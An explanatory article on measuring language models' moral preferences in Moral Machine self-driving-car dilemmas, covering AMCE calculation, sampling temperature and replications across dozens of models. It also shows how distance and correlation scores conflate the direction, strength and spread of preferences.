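# Why language models state majority moral preferences more strongly than people do

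## How dilemma studies measure moral preferences

Researchers have tested many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on moral dilemmas that large numbers of people had already answered, especially the crash scenarios of the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The models often side with the human majority, and do so more consistently than people do. In some dilemmas, a car must kill either people or pets. Scores for these range from -1 (the pets always survive) to 1 (the people always survive), with 0 meaning no preference. The 2023 and 2024 versions of OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored above 0.9, while human respondents scored about 0.6.

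A score of 0.6 corresponds to sparing the people in about 80% of choices, and a score of 0.9 to sparing them in 95%. So GPT-4 and the human respondents favour the same side, but GPT-4 goes against it at most a quarter as often. This doesn't show that GPT-4 values human life more, or that one person in five would rather save the dog. Most respondents may spare people in most dilemmas but make an exception when, for example, the people are crossing on a red light. The scores also don't establish which figure a machine ought to have. Interpreting them requires knowing how the experiment produces them.

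### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016 as a kind of game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made there up to December 2017 by 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a self-driving car whose brakes had just failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and every death was certain. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred.

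This format is a forced choice between two options, with no way to abstain, declare a tie or draw lots. It records which option a visitor prefers but not how strongly, so the same click can come from someone who agonised for a minute or someone who never doubted. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, go further and argue that the format itself produces the apparent wish to value some lives more than others.

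Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Two dilemmas contrasted the groups on each of six attributes (species, number of characters, age, social status, fitness and gender), and one was random. The software also randomly varied three more attributes: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. In total, there were nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

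The software matched the two groups closely. In an age dilemma, every younger character had an older counterpart of the same sex on the other side, so sex and group size couldn't explain a preference for the young. In a dilemma about numbers, one side had the same characters as the other plus one to four more.

The respondents were volunteers who came across the website, and those who filled in its optional survey were mostly men with a college education in their 20s and 30s. On average they favoured one side of all nine attributes, in this order of strength:

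| Respondents tended to spare | rather than | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| humans | pets | about 0.6 |
| the larger group | the smaller group | between 0.49 and about 0.6 |
| the young | the elderly | 0.49 |
| pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| people of higher status | people of lower status | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| the fit | the large | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
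| females | males | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| pedestrians | passengers | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| those who live if the car stays on course | those who live if it swerves | 0.06 |

Only the values for age (0.49) and inaction (0.06) are exact, though the order of the rows is reliable. Awad and colleagues print these two numbers and show the other seven as bars, which is one reason later papers quote slightly different human figures for the same experiment.

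### The average marginal component effect

The scores in the table are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. An AMCE is the change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. It comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method that randomly varies many attributes at once and estimates the effect of each.

The calculation starts by splitting every dilemma into two rows, one per group. The row of the group that survives gets a 1 and the row of the group that dies gets a 0. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), the files behind an early test of four models, keep this layout and put the 1s and 0s in a column named "Saved". For species, the AMCE is then a difference between two averages:

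$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{\text{groups of people spared}}{\text{groups of people at risk}} - \frac{\text{groups of pets spared}}{\text{groups of pets at risk}}$$

Five invented choices are enough to run it once:

| Dilemma | Dies if the car stays | Choice | People's row | Pets' row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pets | stay | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | people | swerve | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pets | stay | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | people | stay | 0 | 1 |
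| 5 | people | swerve | 1 | 0 |

The people survive in four dilemmas out of five and the pets in one, so the AMCE for species is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. In the same five dilemmas, the car stays on course three times and swerves twice, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2. This second estimate is unreliable with so few dilemmas, because the people happen to be in the car's path in three of the five, and saving them there requires swerving. Over millions of dilemmas, random assignment puts people and pets in the car's path about equally often, so the two effects can be measured separately.

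The actual estimate needs one more step. Some combinations can't occur (passengers never cross on red), and the website showed dilemmas without traffic lights more often than dilemmas with them. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues therefore allow for taking the difference separately within each subgroup $r$ of comparable rows and then averaging the differences:

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_r P(r)\,\left(\bar{Y}_{1r} - \bar{Y}_{0r}\right)$$

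Here $\bar{Y}_{1r}$ is the average of the 1s and 0s for the first level of the attribute (people) in subgroup $r$, $\bar{Y}_{0r}$ is the average for the second level (pets), and $P(r)$ is the weight of the subgroup. In practice, the estimates come from a linear regression that gives more weight to rarer kinds of rows.

### Turning an AMCE into a share of choices

A share is easier to picture than a difference between probabilities, and for most purposes the conversion is simple. Suppose that every dilemma sets people against pets and that a share $p$ of the choices spares the people. The pets then survive in the remaining $1 - p$, and the AMCE is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. Solving for the share gives

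$$p = \frac{1 + \text{AMCE}}{2}$$

An AMCE of 0.6 corresponds to 80% of choices, and 0.9 to 95%. The human AMCE of 0.49 for age means that people spared the younger group in about 75% of choices, and the 0.06 for inaction means that they kept the car on course in 53%.

The derivation assumes that every dilemma sets the attribute's two levels against each other and that both rows of each dilemma count equally. Species, age, fitness, gender and number of characters meet the first condition within their own dilemmas, and inaction meets it in all dilemmas. The weights slightly violate the second condition because a passenger's row never has a traffic light, while the row for the pedestrians opposite may have one, so the two rows can be weighted differently. The result is a weighted share that may differ from the raw count.

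The conversion needs more care for three attributes. Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of law only from dilemmas in which pedestrians crossing on green face pedestrians crossing on red, and the effect of being a pedestrian only from dilemmas that set pedestrians against passengers where there are no traffic lights. The converted shares apply only to those subsets, not to the other dilemmas, where both groups may be on foot or there may be no light. For social status, Awad and colleagues leave out dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals. According to the data files for the language models, filtering single rows can leave a row without its partner, so the two averages may not add up to one. The share for numbers is exact enough, but it pools dilemmas with one extra life at stake and dilemmas with four.

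The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the experimenter includes. Late in the experiment, the website added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as young against young. Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results and noted that giving them equal weight would roughly halve the five AMCEs concerned. When young face young, half of the young groups survive whatever the respondent chooses. Averaging that 50% with the 74.5% from the original dilemmas gives about 62% for the young. The same calculation gives about 38% for the elderly, so the AMCE falls from 0.49 to about 0.25 even though nobody's preference between young and old has changed. Comparing a model with people therefore requires the same mix of dilemmas for both.

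### Giving the test to a language model

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, adapted the test for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. He wrote a program that generated 50,000 dilemmas by the original rules and described each in two paragraphs of text. In "Case 1", for example, a car drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red. In "Case 2", the car swerves into a barrier and kills its three passengers. Before each dilemma, he instructed the model to choose one of the two cases. He used only 10,000 of the dilemmas for GPT-4 because of cost. He then analyzed the choices with the code that Awad and colleagues had published. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, later applied the same procedure to 75 model configurations.

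The text format departs slightly from the original, which showed human visitors pictures with an optional written description. Visitors who opened the description showed larger effects than those who didn't, so a model that only gets text is perhaps closer to that group than to the whole sample.

A language model can also decline to choose, which the website did not allow. Takemoto discarded every answer that didn't clearly pick a case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a usable answer about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 nearly always, and the smaller Llama 2 model about 80% of the time. A larger version of Llama 2 answered almost none of the dilemmas, so Takemoto left it out. A model's AMCE therefore describes only the dilemmas it answered. For GPT-4, the missing answers are too few to matter much for the comparison with people. Suppose its AMCE for species is 0.9 among usable answers, and 5% of the species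 dilemmas went unanswered. Even if every missing answer had favoured the pets, the AMCE would only fall to about 0.8. With a fifth of the answers missing, as for the smaller Llama 2, the same worst case would lower the AMCE from 0.9 to 0.52, which is below the human score.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, handled refusals differently. They wrote the start of the answer, up to "it should save", and let the model continue, which produced a binary choice in most cases. They also presented each pair of options in both orders, and they dropped the wording about swerving because models reacted to the word itself. They report shares instead of AMCEs, so a preference they report as 0.8 corresponds to an AMCE of 0.6.

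The two studies differ in another setting that bears directly on strength. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software then draws one. Temperature controls the draw: higher values make the less probable answers more frequent. If a model gives the answer "spare the people" a probability $p$ at temperature 1, and "spare the pets" the rest, then at temperature $T$ the first answer comes up with probability

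$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Changing the sampling temperature can change a model's AMCE even though the model itself stays the same. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to sparing the people in every dilemma, it spares them in 60% of its answers at temperature 1 and has an AMCE of 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the share rises to 69% and the AMCE to about 0.38. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100% and the AMCE approaches 1.

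Takemoto left temperature at each model's default. Jin and colleagues set it to zero so that others could reproduce their results, but this changes what a share means. At temperature zero a model gives one fixed answer to each dilemma, so a share of 80% means that it spares the people in 80% of the dilemmas. Among human respondents, 80% is a share of all their answers, and some respondents may have disagreed about the same dilemma.

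### Direction, strength and spread

Models and people can be compared on the direction, strength and spread of their preferences. Direction is which of two options respondents favour on average, such as people over pets. Strength is how far the share choosing that option is from an even split. Spread is how answers to the same dilemma vary, either between respondents or when one model answers repeatedly.

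Strength and spread are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same thing in a single dilemma. For example, if 80% of respondents spare the people, 20% disagree. Across many dilemmas, they can differ. Suppose we have 100 dilemmas between people and pets, with 100 answers to each from human respondents and 100 from each of four invented models.

| Respondents | Answers that spare the people | AMCE | Compared with the humans |
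|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80 of 100 in every dilemma | 0.6 | |
| Model A | 95 of 100 in every dilemma | 0.9 | same direction, greater strength, less spread |
| Model B | all 100 in 80 dilemmas, none in the other 20 | 0.6 | same direction and strength, no spread |
| Model C | 80 of 100 in 80 dilemmas, 20 of 100 in the other 20 | 0.36 | same direction and spread, less strength |
| Model D | 20 of 100 in every dilemma | -0.6 | same strength and spread, opposite direction |

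Model A shows exaggeration because its AMCE has the same sign as the human AMCE but is larger in size. Model C shows attenuation because its AMCE has the same sign but is smaller. Model D shows reversal because its AMCE has the opposite sign. Model B's AMCE exactly matches the human one, so comparing AMCEs cannot detect that Model B always gives the same answer to a given dilemma, while human respondents split four to one on every dilemma.

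Information theory can distinguish Model B from the humans. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) measures uncertainty in a model's moral choices by total entropy, which is the sum of conditional entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures unpredictability. For a choice between two options, it is 1 bit at an even split and 0 when the answer is certain. In the example, total entropy is the unpredictability of the answer to a randomly chosen dilemma. Conditional entropy is the average unpredictability that remains once the dilemma is known, and mutual information is the part that depends on which dilemma was chosen. The humans and Model B both have a total entropy of 0.72 bits, the value for an 80% share, but it is all conditional entropy for the humans and all mutual information for Model B.

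Measuring spread requires several answers to the same dilemma, and the standard test of language models doesn't collect them. Takemoto's 2023 study took one answer per dilemma. An AMCE of 0.9 from such a test could come from a model that occasionally changes its answer when any dilemma is repeated, like Model A, or from one that always spares the pets in the same 5% of dilemmas and the humans in the rest.

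The human data have a similar but partial gap. A visitor almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so the experiment can't show whether people would repeat their answers. It can show disagreement between people, but only on dilemmas that many people answered. Two of the 13 dilemmas in each session were about species, which produced about 6 million decisions across some 3.5 million distinct dilemmas, or fewer than two answers each on average. But there are only 648 distinct dilemmas in which a single person faces a single pet. If the website drew all five group sizes equally often, each of those has close to 1,900 answers, enough to see how people divide.

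## What the Moral Machine replications found

The claim that language models side with the majority more firmly than people do goes back to Takemoto's test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the smaller Llama 2. He suggested that models might lean toward "more uncompromising decisions", in contrast to the "milder inclinations of humans". A later test of 52 models supports this for some attributes, especially the preference for sparing people over pets. On other attributes, many models have weaker preferences than people or favour the opposite side, and a single update can change which pattern a model shows.

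### The first four models

Even among these four models, the results are mixed. The models don't all care most about the things that people care most about:

| Respondents | Three strongest preferences |
|---|---|
| Humans | humans over pets, larger groups, the young |
| GPT-3.5 | larger groups, humans over pets, females |
| GPT-4 | humans over pets, larger groups, pedestrians crossing legally |
| PaLM 2 | pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, females |
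| Llama 2 | larger groups, people of higher status, passengers over pedestrians |

Age is among the three strongest preferences for people but not for any of the models.

GPT-4 fits Takemoto's description best. It favoured the same side as people on most attributes, and its preferences for humans over pets, for larger groups and for legal crossing were clearly stronger than people's. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 fit it in part. Like GPT-4, they favoured pedestrians and females, whom people favour only slightly. Llama 2 hardly fits it. It was close to neutral between humans and pets, where people have their strongest preference, and it leaned slightly towards males and towards pedestrians crossing on red.

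Some of the models' preferences were also the opposite of people's. Every model except Llama 2 was somewhat more likely to spare large people than athletes, whereas human respondents favoured athletes. Only PaLM 2 tended to spare the smaller group, and it also leaned towards sparing people of lower status.

Takemoto asked PaLM 2 for its reasons because its preference for saving smaller groups was strange. He used dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides, no traffic lights and no swerving. When PaLM 2 sacrificed the larger group, it frequently justified the choice by claiming that fewer people would die. It often gave the same reason for sacrificing athletes instead of large people, although the two groups were equal in number.

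PaLM 2 may have favored saving more people but misread the dilemmas. Its AMCE for number was about -0.3, so it spared the larger group in roughly 35% of choices. If it always favored the larger group, it chose the wrong case in the other 65%. Random errors can't explain that, because choosing at random would give an AMCE of 0. PaLM 2 would have to misread the dilemmas systematically, for example by mixing up the group that dies and the group that survives. PaLM 2's stated reasons don't prove that this happened, since a model's explanation of a choice need not describe what produced it. But they show that a negative AMCE is not by itself evidence of an unusual moral view.

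Random confusion can still weaken a preference. If a model confuses the two cases in a fraction $m$ of dilemmas, regardless of which groups they contain, each AMCE is multiplied by $1 - 2m$. Confusing them a quarter of the time would halve every AMCE. Comprehension errors could therefore explain some of the weak preferences of small models, possibly including Llama 2's near-neutrality between humans and pets.

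### Extending the test to 52 models

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reused the earlier instructions and each model's default settings. It tested the four original models and many others, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Google's Gemini and Gemma, and newer versions of Llama. Most of the well-known models answered 10,000 dilemmas, while the more expensive o1 answered 5,000.

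Those numbers are large enough to compare the models with people. If the dilemmas had the same mix as on the original website, where two in 13 concerned each attribute, then about 1,500 of 10,000 dilemmas concerned any one attribute, such as age or species. The 95% margin of error for an AMCE is then about ±0.05, or about ±0.07 for o1, so chance alone wouldn't produce a gap of 0.3 between a model and people.

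The table shows the values Ahmad and Takemoto give in their descriptions of five groups of models. Positive values favour the side named in the first column. A dash means they don't single out a value for that group. They give no figures for inaction in these descriptions, so the table leaves it out.

| Side favoured by humans | Humans | GPT-3.5, later versions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 |
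|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.2 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | above 0.7 |
| the larger group | 0.6 or 0.7 | – | above 0.9 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| the young | 0.5 | about 0 | – | 0.2 | – | – |
| legal crossing | 0.3 or 0.4 | about 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | – |
| higher status | 0.3 | – | – | – | -0.3 | – |
| the fit | 0.2 | 0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 | about -0.5 | -0.3 |
| females | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 to above 0.4 |
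| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | -0.4 | -0.7 to 0.7 |

Three of the human AMCEs differ between passages of the article. For gender, Ahmad and Takemoto compare the GPT models with a human AMCE of 0.1 but the Claude models with a human AMCE of 0.3. The large gaps remain with either value, because GPT-4's AMCE is 0.4 and the Claude models' is 0.7. For small gaps, the result depends on which value is used. GPT-4o's 0.1 matches people if the human value is 0.1, but shows a weaker preference than people's if it is 0.3.

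The human value for number has a different problem. In his charts for the first four models, Takemoto compares each model's average effect with the human effect of four additional characters. People presumably feel more strongly about saving four extra lives than one, so this human value is higher than the average across all group sizes. The 0.7 in the table is probably the same figure, because Awad and colleagues rank the average effect of number below the effect of species, which is about 0.6. If so, GPT-4 exceeds people by more than the table suggests, and GPT-4o, which appears to match them at 0.7, mildly exaggerates their preference.

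### Where models are stronger than people

The clearest exaggeration is in the preference for humans over pets, where people score 0.6. GPT-4, GPT-4o, the three Claude models in the table and every version of Gemini score higher, as does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores more than 0.8.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o also favor pedestrians who cross legally more strongly than people do. When the choice is between pedestrians crossing on green and pedestrians crossing on red, people spare those crossing on green about 65% to 70% of the time, GPT-4 about 80%, and GPT-4o about 90%.

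GPT-4 also exaggerates the human preference for pedestrians over passengers. About 55% of human choices in the relevant dilemmas favour the pedestrians, compared with about 75% of GPT-4's. The distortion is more modest in the case of the pets, where a large majority of people already favour the choice that GPT-4 makes almost every time. Somebody who inferred human opinion from GPT-4's answers would think that people clearly favour pedestrians over passengers, when they are close to evenly divided.

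Ratios are an unreliable measure of this difference. By ratio, GPT-4 exaggerates the preference for pedestrians fivefold and the preference for humans over pets by half. A human value rounded to 0.1 could have been anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which changes the ratio by a factor of three. And an AMCE can't exceed 1, so no model could exaggerate a human preference of 0.6 by more than about two thirds.

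The same ceiling affects how Ahmad and Takemoto identify exaggeration. They describe a model's preference as disproportionately strong when it exceeds the human AMCE by more than about 0.3. On species, a model has to score above 0.9 to meet that criterion, so a model that spares the humans in 94% of choices would not meet it. On pedestrians, any score above 0.4 is enough. Their criterion therefore makes exaggeration easier to detect where people are nearly indifferent than where they agree.

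GPT-4 and GPT-4o also exaggerate different preferences. The AMCE for legal crossing rose from 0.6 in GPT-4 to 0.8 in GPT-4o, while the AMCE for females fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and that for larger groups fell from above 0.9 to 0.7. Whatever makes these models more extreme than people doesn't affect every preference equally.

### Where models are weaker or favour the other side

The models with reported values have a weaker age preference than people do. GPT-4o's AMCE is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people. It spares the young in 60% of choices, while people do so in 75%. GPT-4o therefore goes against the human majority more often than human respondents do, whereas with pets it does so less often. The later versions of GPT-3.5 show almost no preference between young and old.

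More models reverse the human preference on fitness than on any other attribute in the table. People spare the fitter group in about 60% of choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o slightly favour large people, Gemini favours them more clearly, and the three Claude models favour them strongly. The Claude models score about -0.5, which means they spare the fitter group in about a quarter of choices.

The same three Claude models also reverse the human preference on social status, with about equal strength. According to *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, the analysis of status compares groups that include executives with groups that include homeless people. An AMCE of -0.3 therefore means the models spared the executives' side about 35% of the time. Human respondents spared it about 65% of the time.

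Ahmad and Takemoto found that two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed a second group. They strongly favoured pedestrians (AMCE 0.5), while the other three favoured passengers (AMCE -0.4). Haiku and Sonnet also exaggerated the human preference for legal crossing (0.7).

Reversals differ a lot in strength. GPT-4's preference for large people, at -0.1, is weaker than the human preference for the fit. The Claude models also prefer large people, but more than twice as strongly as humans prefer the fit. On pedestrians versus passengers, the Claude models score -0.4, about four times the size of the human 0.1 and in the opposite direction. Strong reversals like these support the claim that models hold stronger preferences than people, but contradict the claim that models exaggerate what most people prefer.

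Some of the smallest models differ from people on more basic questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), spared the smaller group more often than the larger one, with an AMCE of -0.3. Three other small Llama models favoured males. Among the openly available models, larger ones were generally closer to people. Ahmad and Takemoto found relatively close agreement in those with more than 10 billion parameters and in the commercial models. As with PaLM 2, it is hard to tell how many of the small models' reversals are moral preferences rather than failures to understand the dilemma.

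Ahmad and Takemoto publish 468 AMCEs, covering 52 models and nine attributes, in a supplementary file. They chose the values in their main text to illustrate notable cases, so those values can't show how common each pattern is overall, but they do show where each is concentrated. The larger commercial models typically exaggerate people's preference for sparing humans over pets. Attenuation appears on age, and reversal on fitness. Models tend to be far more one-sided than people on pedestrians against passengers, but different models favor different sides.

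### How much an update can change

Many of these results belong to one dated version of a model. Companies often update a model while keeping its name, and Ahmad and Takemoto tested several versions where they could. Some changes were larger than any gap between GPT-4 and people:

| Change | Side favoured by positive values | Before | After | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 to later versions | legal crossing | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3 or 0.4 |
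| GPT-3.5, earlier to later versions | humans over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 to January 2024 | the fit | -0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro | pedestrians over passengers | -0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 to version 002 | pedestrians over passengers | -0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

On two attributes, GPT-3.5's preferences went from stronger than people's to weaker across versions. Its preference for sparing people who cross legally was stronger at first, but later versions had almost no preference. Its preference for humans over pets went from slightly stronger than people's to much weaker. Testing only one version would have shown either exaggeration or attenuation, and either result would have been accurate for that version.

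Gemini 1.5 Flash changed even more. Version 001 spared the passengers in about 85% of the relevant choices, while version 002 spared the pedestrians in about 85%. By the definitions used here, the model moved from reversal to exaggeration. But both versions strongly favored one side on a question that divides people almost evenly, which makes it doubtful that version 002 had learned the human preference and amplified it. Something else may have made its preference strong, and the direction may have matched the human majority more or less by accident.

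GPT-4's preferences stayed nearly the same from March 2023 to January 2024, so its exaggeration isn't specific to one release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences also changed little between updates. Newer versions didn't reliably agree more with people. Agreement improved from Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet but worsened from Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku.

### The same dilemmas in other languages

The results above come from dilemmas in English. Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages, using dilemmas about species, number of lives, age, fitness, gender and status. They found that most of the models aligned poorly with human preferences and that agreement varied considerably between languages. In an earlier version of the study, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, they translated 1,000 dilemmas and compared the models' answers in each language with those of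 people who speak it. The models came closer to people in some languages, such as English and Korean, than in others.

This poor alignment is evidence that the models' preferences differ from people's, but it doesn't establish that they are stronger. A model that spares the young in 90% of choices and one that spares them in 60% are both 15 percentage points away from the human 75%, though only the first exaggerates the human preference.

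Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which can make even a slight preference look completely one-sided. A model whose share was higher than the human share in their test might therefore not exceed it in Takemoto's, which used the default settings.

Other researchers who put Moral Machine dilemmas to models in several languages also found that every model departed from human preferences, in some cases very strongly, and that the same model's preferences could change with the language. Here, too, a strong departure from human preferences could mean that a model has an extreme version of the human preference, has no preference, or prefers the other side. The multilingual work mainly adds a reason for caution about the English results. Even if GPT-4's preference for humans over pets is above 0.9 in English, it may not be in every language.

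### Which parts hold for newer models

The AMCEs above all come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Some of the pattern was stable across those two years. GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024 both exaggerated people's preferences for pedestrians, for legal crossing and for humans over pets, and both slightly reversed the preference for fit people. GPT-4o no longer exaggerated the gender preference, at least if the human value is 0.1.

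The most advanced OpenAI model in the test was o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Ahmad and Takemoto report that its preferences followed the same pattern as GPT-4o's, so extended reasoning did not make them noticeably milder. The smaller o1-mini had an AMCE of nearly 1.0 for sparing larger groups, so it almost never spared the smaller group. For pedestrians versus passengers, its AMCE matched the human value of 0.1, unlike that of almost every other model with a reported value.

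The newest large comparison is Takemoto's 2026 study of 75 model configurations, 95% of which came out in 2024 or 2025. He mainly measured distance from human preferences, which was smaller for larger models and for models that reason at length. After he accounted for these two factors, a later release date made no detectable difference, although two years is a short period in which to detect a trend. The distances don't show whether the remaining gap comes from models exaggerating, weakening or reversing human preferences.

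*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that strength is still part of the problem. Researchers randomly disabled parts of each model while it was answering, and the models' choices became less predictable overall and moved closer to human preferences. If the models' preferences had mostly been too weak, the added randomness would probably have moved them further away, so the result suggests that many were too strong. It doesn't show that the models favoured the same side as people, because weakening a strong preference for the opposite side also brings it closer to the human value.

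## How scores confuse direction, strength and priorities

Ahmad and Takemoto condense each model's nine AMCEs into one number, their distance from the human AMCEs. GPT-4 has the smallest distance of all the model families, although it exaggerates at least five human preferences. This is possible because the distance adds up differences of every kind, so a model that overstates human preferences can score the same as one with almost no preferences.

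### Four scores

Let $h_i$ be the human AMCE for attribute $i$, $m_i$ the model's AMCE, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ their averages over all attributes.

| Score | Formula | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Matching signs | share of attributes on which $m_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign | direction |
| Correlation | $r = \dfrac{\sum (h_i-\bar{h})(m_i-\bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i-\bar{h})^2 \sum (m_i-\bar{m})^2}}$ | priorities, meaning which preferences are stronger than which |
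| Slope of model on human AMCEs | $b = \dfrac{\sum (h_i-\bar{h})(m_i-\bar{m})}{\sum (h_i-\bar{h})^2}$ | how fast the model's AMCEs rise with the human ones |
| Euclidean distance | $D = \sqrt{\sum (m_i-h_i)^2}$ | the size of the differences |

Some invented models show where the scores disagree. The example uses only the six attributes that the dilemmas contrast directly, with rounded human AMCEs of 0.6 for species, 0.6 for number, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender.

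| Invented model | Its six AMCEs | Matching signs | Correlation | Slope | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always sides with the majority | all 1 | 6 of 6 | undefined | 0 | 1.58 |
| flips a coin | all 0 | none | undefined | 0 | 1.05 |
| human AMCEs times 1.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.75, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| human AMCEs times 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
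| human AMCEs minus 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, -0.1, -0.2, -0.3 | 3 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| human AMCEs in reverse order | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 6 of 6 | -0.97 | -0.97 | 0.95 |

Scoring by matching signs gives a perfect score to four of these models, including one in which gender has the largest effect and species the smallest. It also counts a tiny reversal the same as a large one, so an AMCE of -0.1 for fitness and one of -0.5 are each a single mismatch.

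The correlation doesn't measure strength, since multiplying all of a model's AMCEs by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. It can also miss differences in direction. The model that subtracts 0.4 from every human AMCE correlates perfectly with people but takes the opposite side on status, fitness and gender. And the correlation can't be computed for the most extreme majority-follower, because that model's AMCEs are all equal.

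The slope correctly measures exaggeration in models that multiply human AMCEs by a constant. But it is 0 for both the majority-follower and the coin-flipper, because neither model's AMCEs rise with the human ones.

Another problem is that correlation and slope depend on which side of each attribute the researcher labels positive. Positive values meant sparing females and pedestrians in Takemoto's first study, but sparing males and passengers in the supplement to his 2026 study. Relabelling changes correlation and slope, even though the choices, matching signs and distance stay the same. For the six attributes on which Ahmad and Takemoto describe GPT-4's AMCEs, the earlier labels give a correlation with people of about 0.73 and a slope of 1.2, while the later labels give 0.97 and 2.0.

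Forcing the regression line through zero removes this dependence, and GPT-4's slope is then about 1.5 with either set of labels. It would also separate the majority-follower (2.1) from the coin-flipper (0). But opposite errors can still cancel out. GPT-4o differs from people by 0.3 or more on five of its seven reported attributes, yet its slope through zero over all seven is about 1.1, which suggests almost human strength.

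### Why a coin-flipper can score better than a majority-follower

The distances of the first two invented models are the most surprising numbers in the table. The majority-follower's distance is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.58$$

and the coin-flipper's is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.05$$

No published study reports these two distances, which are simple arithmetic on rounded values. The rounding hardly matters for age, where Awad and colleagues report 0.49. If each of the other five values is off by up to 0.05, the coin-flipper is still closer to people, at a distance of 0.97 to 1.14, than the majority-follower, at 1.49 to 1.69.

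This happens because most human majorities in the experiment are modest. On species and number, the human AMCE is closer to 1 than to 0, so a model that always sides with the majority matches people better than one with no preference. On status, fitness and gender, the human AMCE is much closer to 0, so the model with no preference matches people better.

Whether that ranking is sensible depends on what the score is for. We could instead measure how often a model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen respondent, with the six kinds of dilemma equally common. The majority-follower would agree about 69% of the time and the coin-flipper 50%. A model that reproduces the human split exactly would agree about 59% of the time, assuming that people split in the same way on all dilemmas of one kind. Exaggerating the majority's preferences therefore raises a score based on agreement with individual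 answers but worsens one based on distance, sometimes by more than having no preferences does.

The published distances cover all nine attributes. Adding legal crossing, pedestrians and inaction to the six main contrasts raises the coin-flipper's distance to about 1.1, or to nearly 1.2 if the human AMCE for number is 0.7. The majority-follower's distance rises to about 1.6, because a model whose choices depend only on the six main contrasts has an AMCE of about 0 on the other three.

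These two values are a useful yardstick for the distances that Ahmad and Takemoto report:

| Model or group | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 with 70 billion parameters | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| median proprietary model | 0.9 |
| median open-source model above 10 billion parameters | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| *coin-flipper (calculated)* | *1.1 to 1.2* |
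| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| median open-source model | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| *majority-follower (calculated)* | *1.6* |
| Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters | 2.0 |

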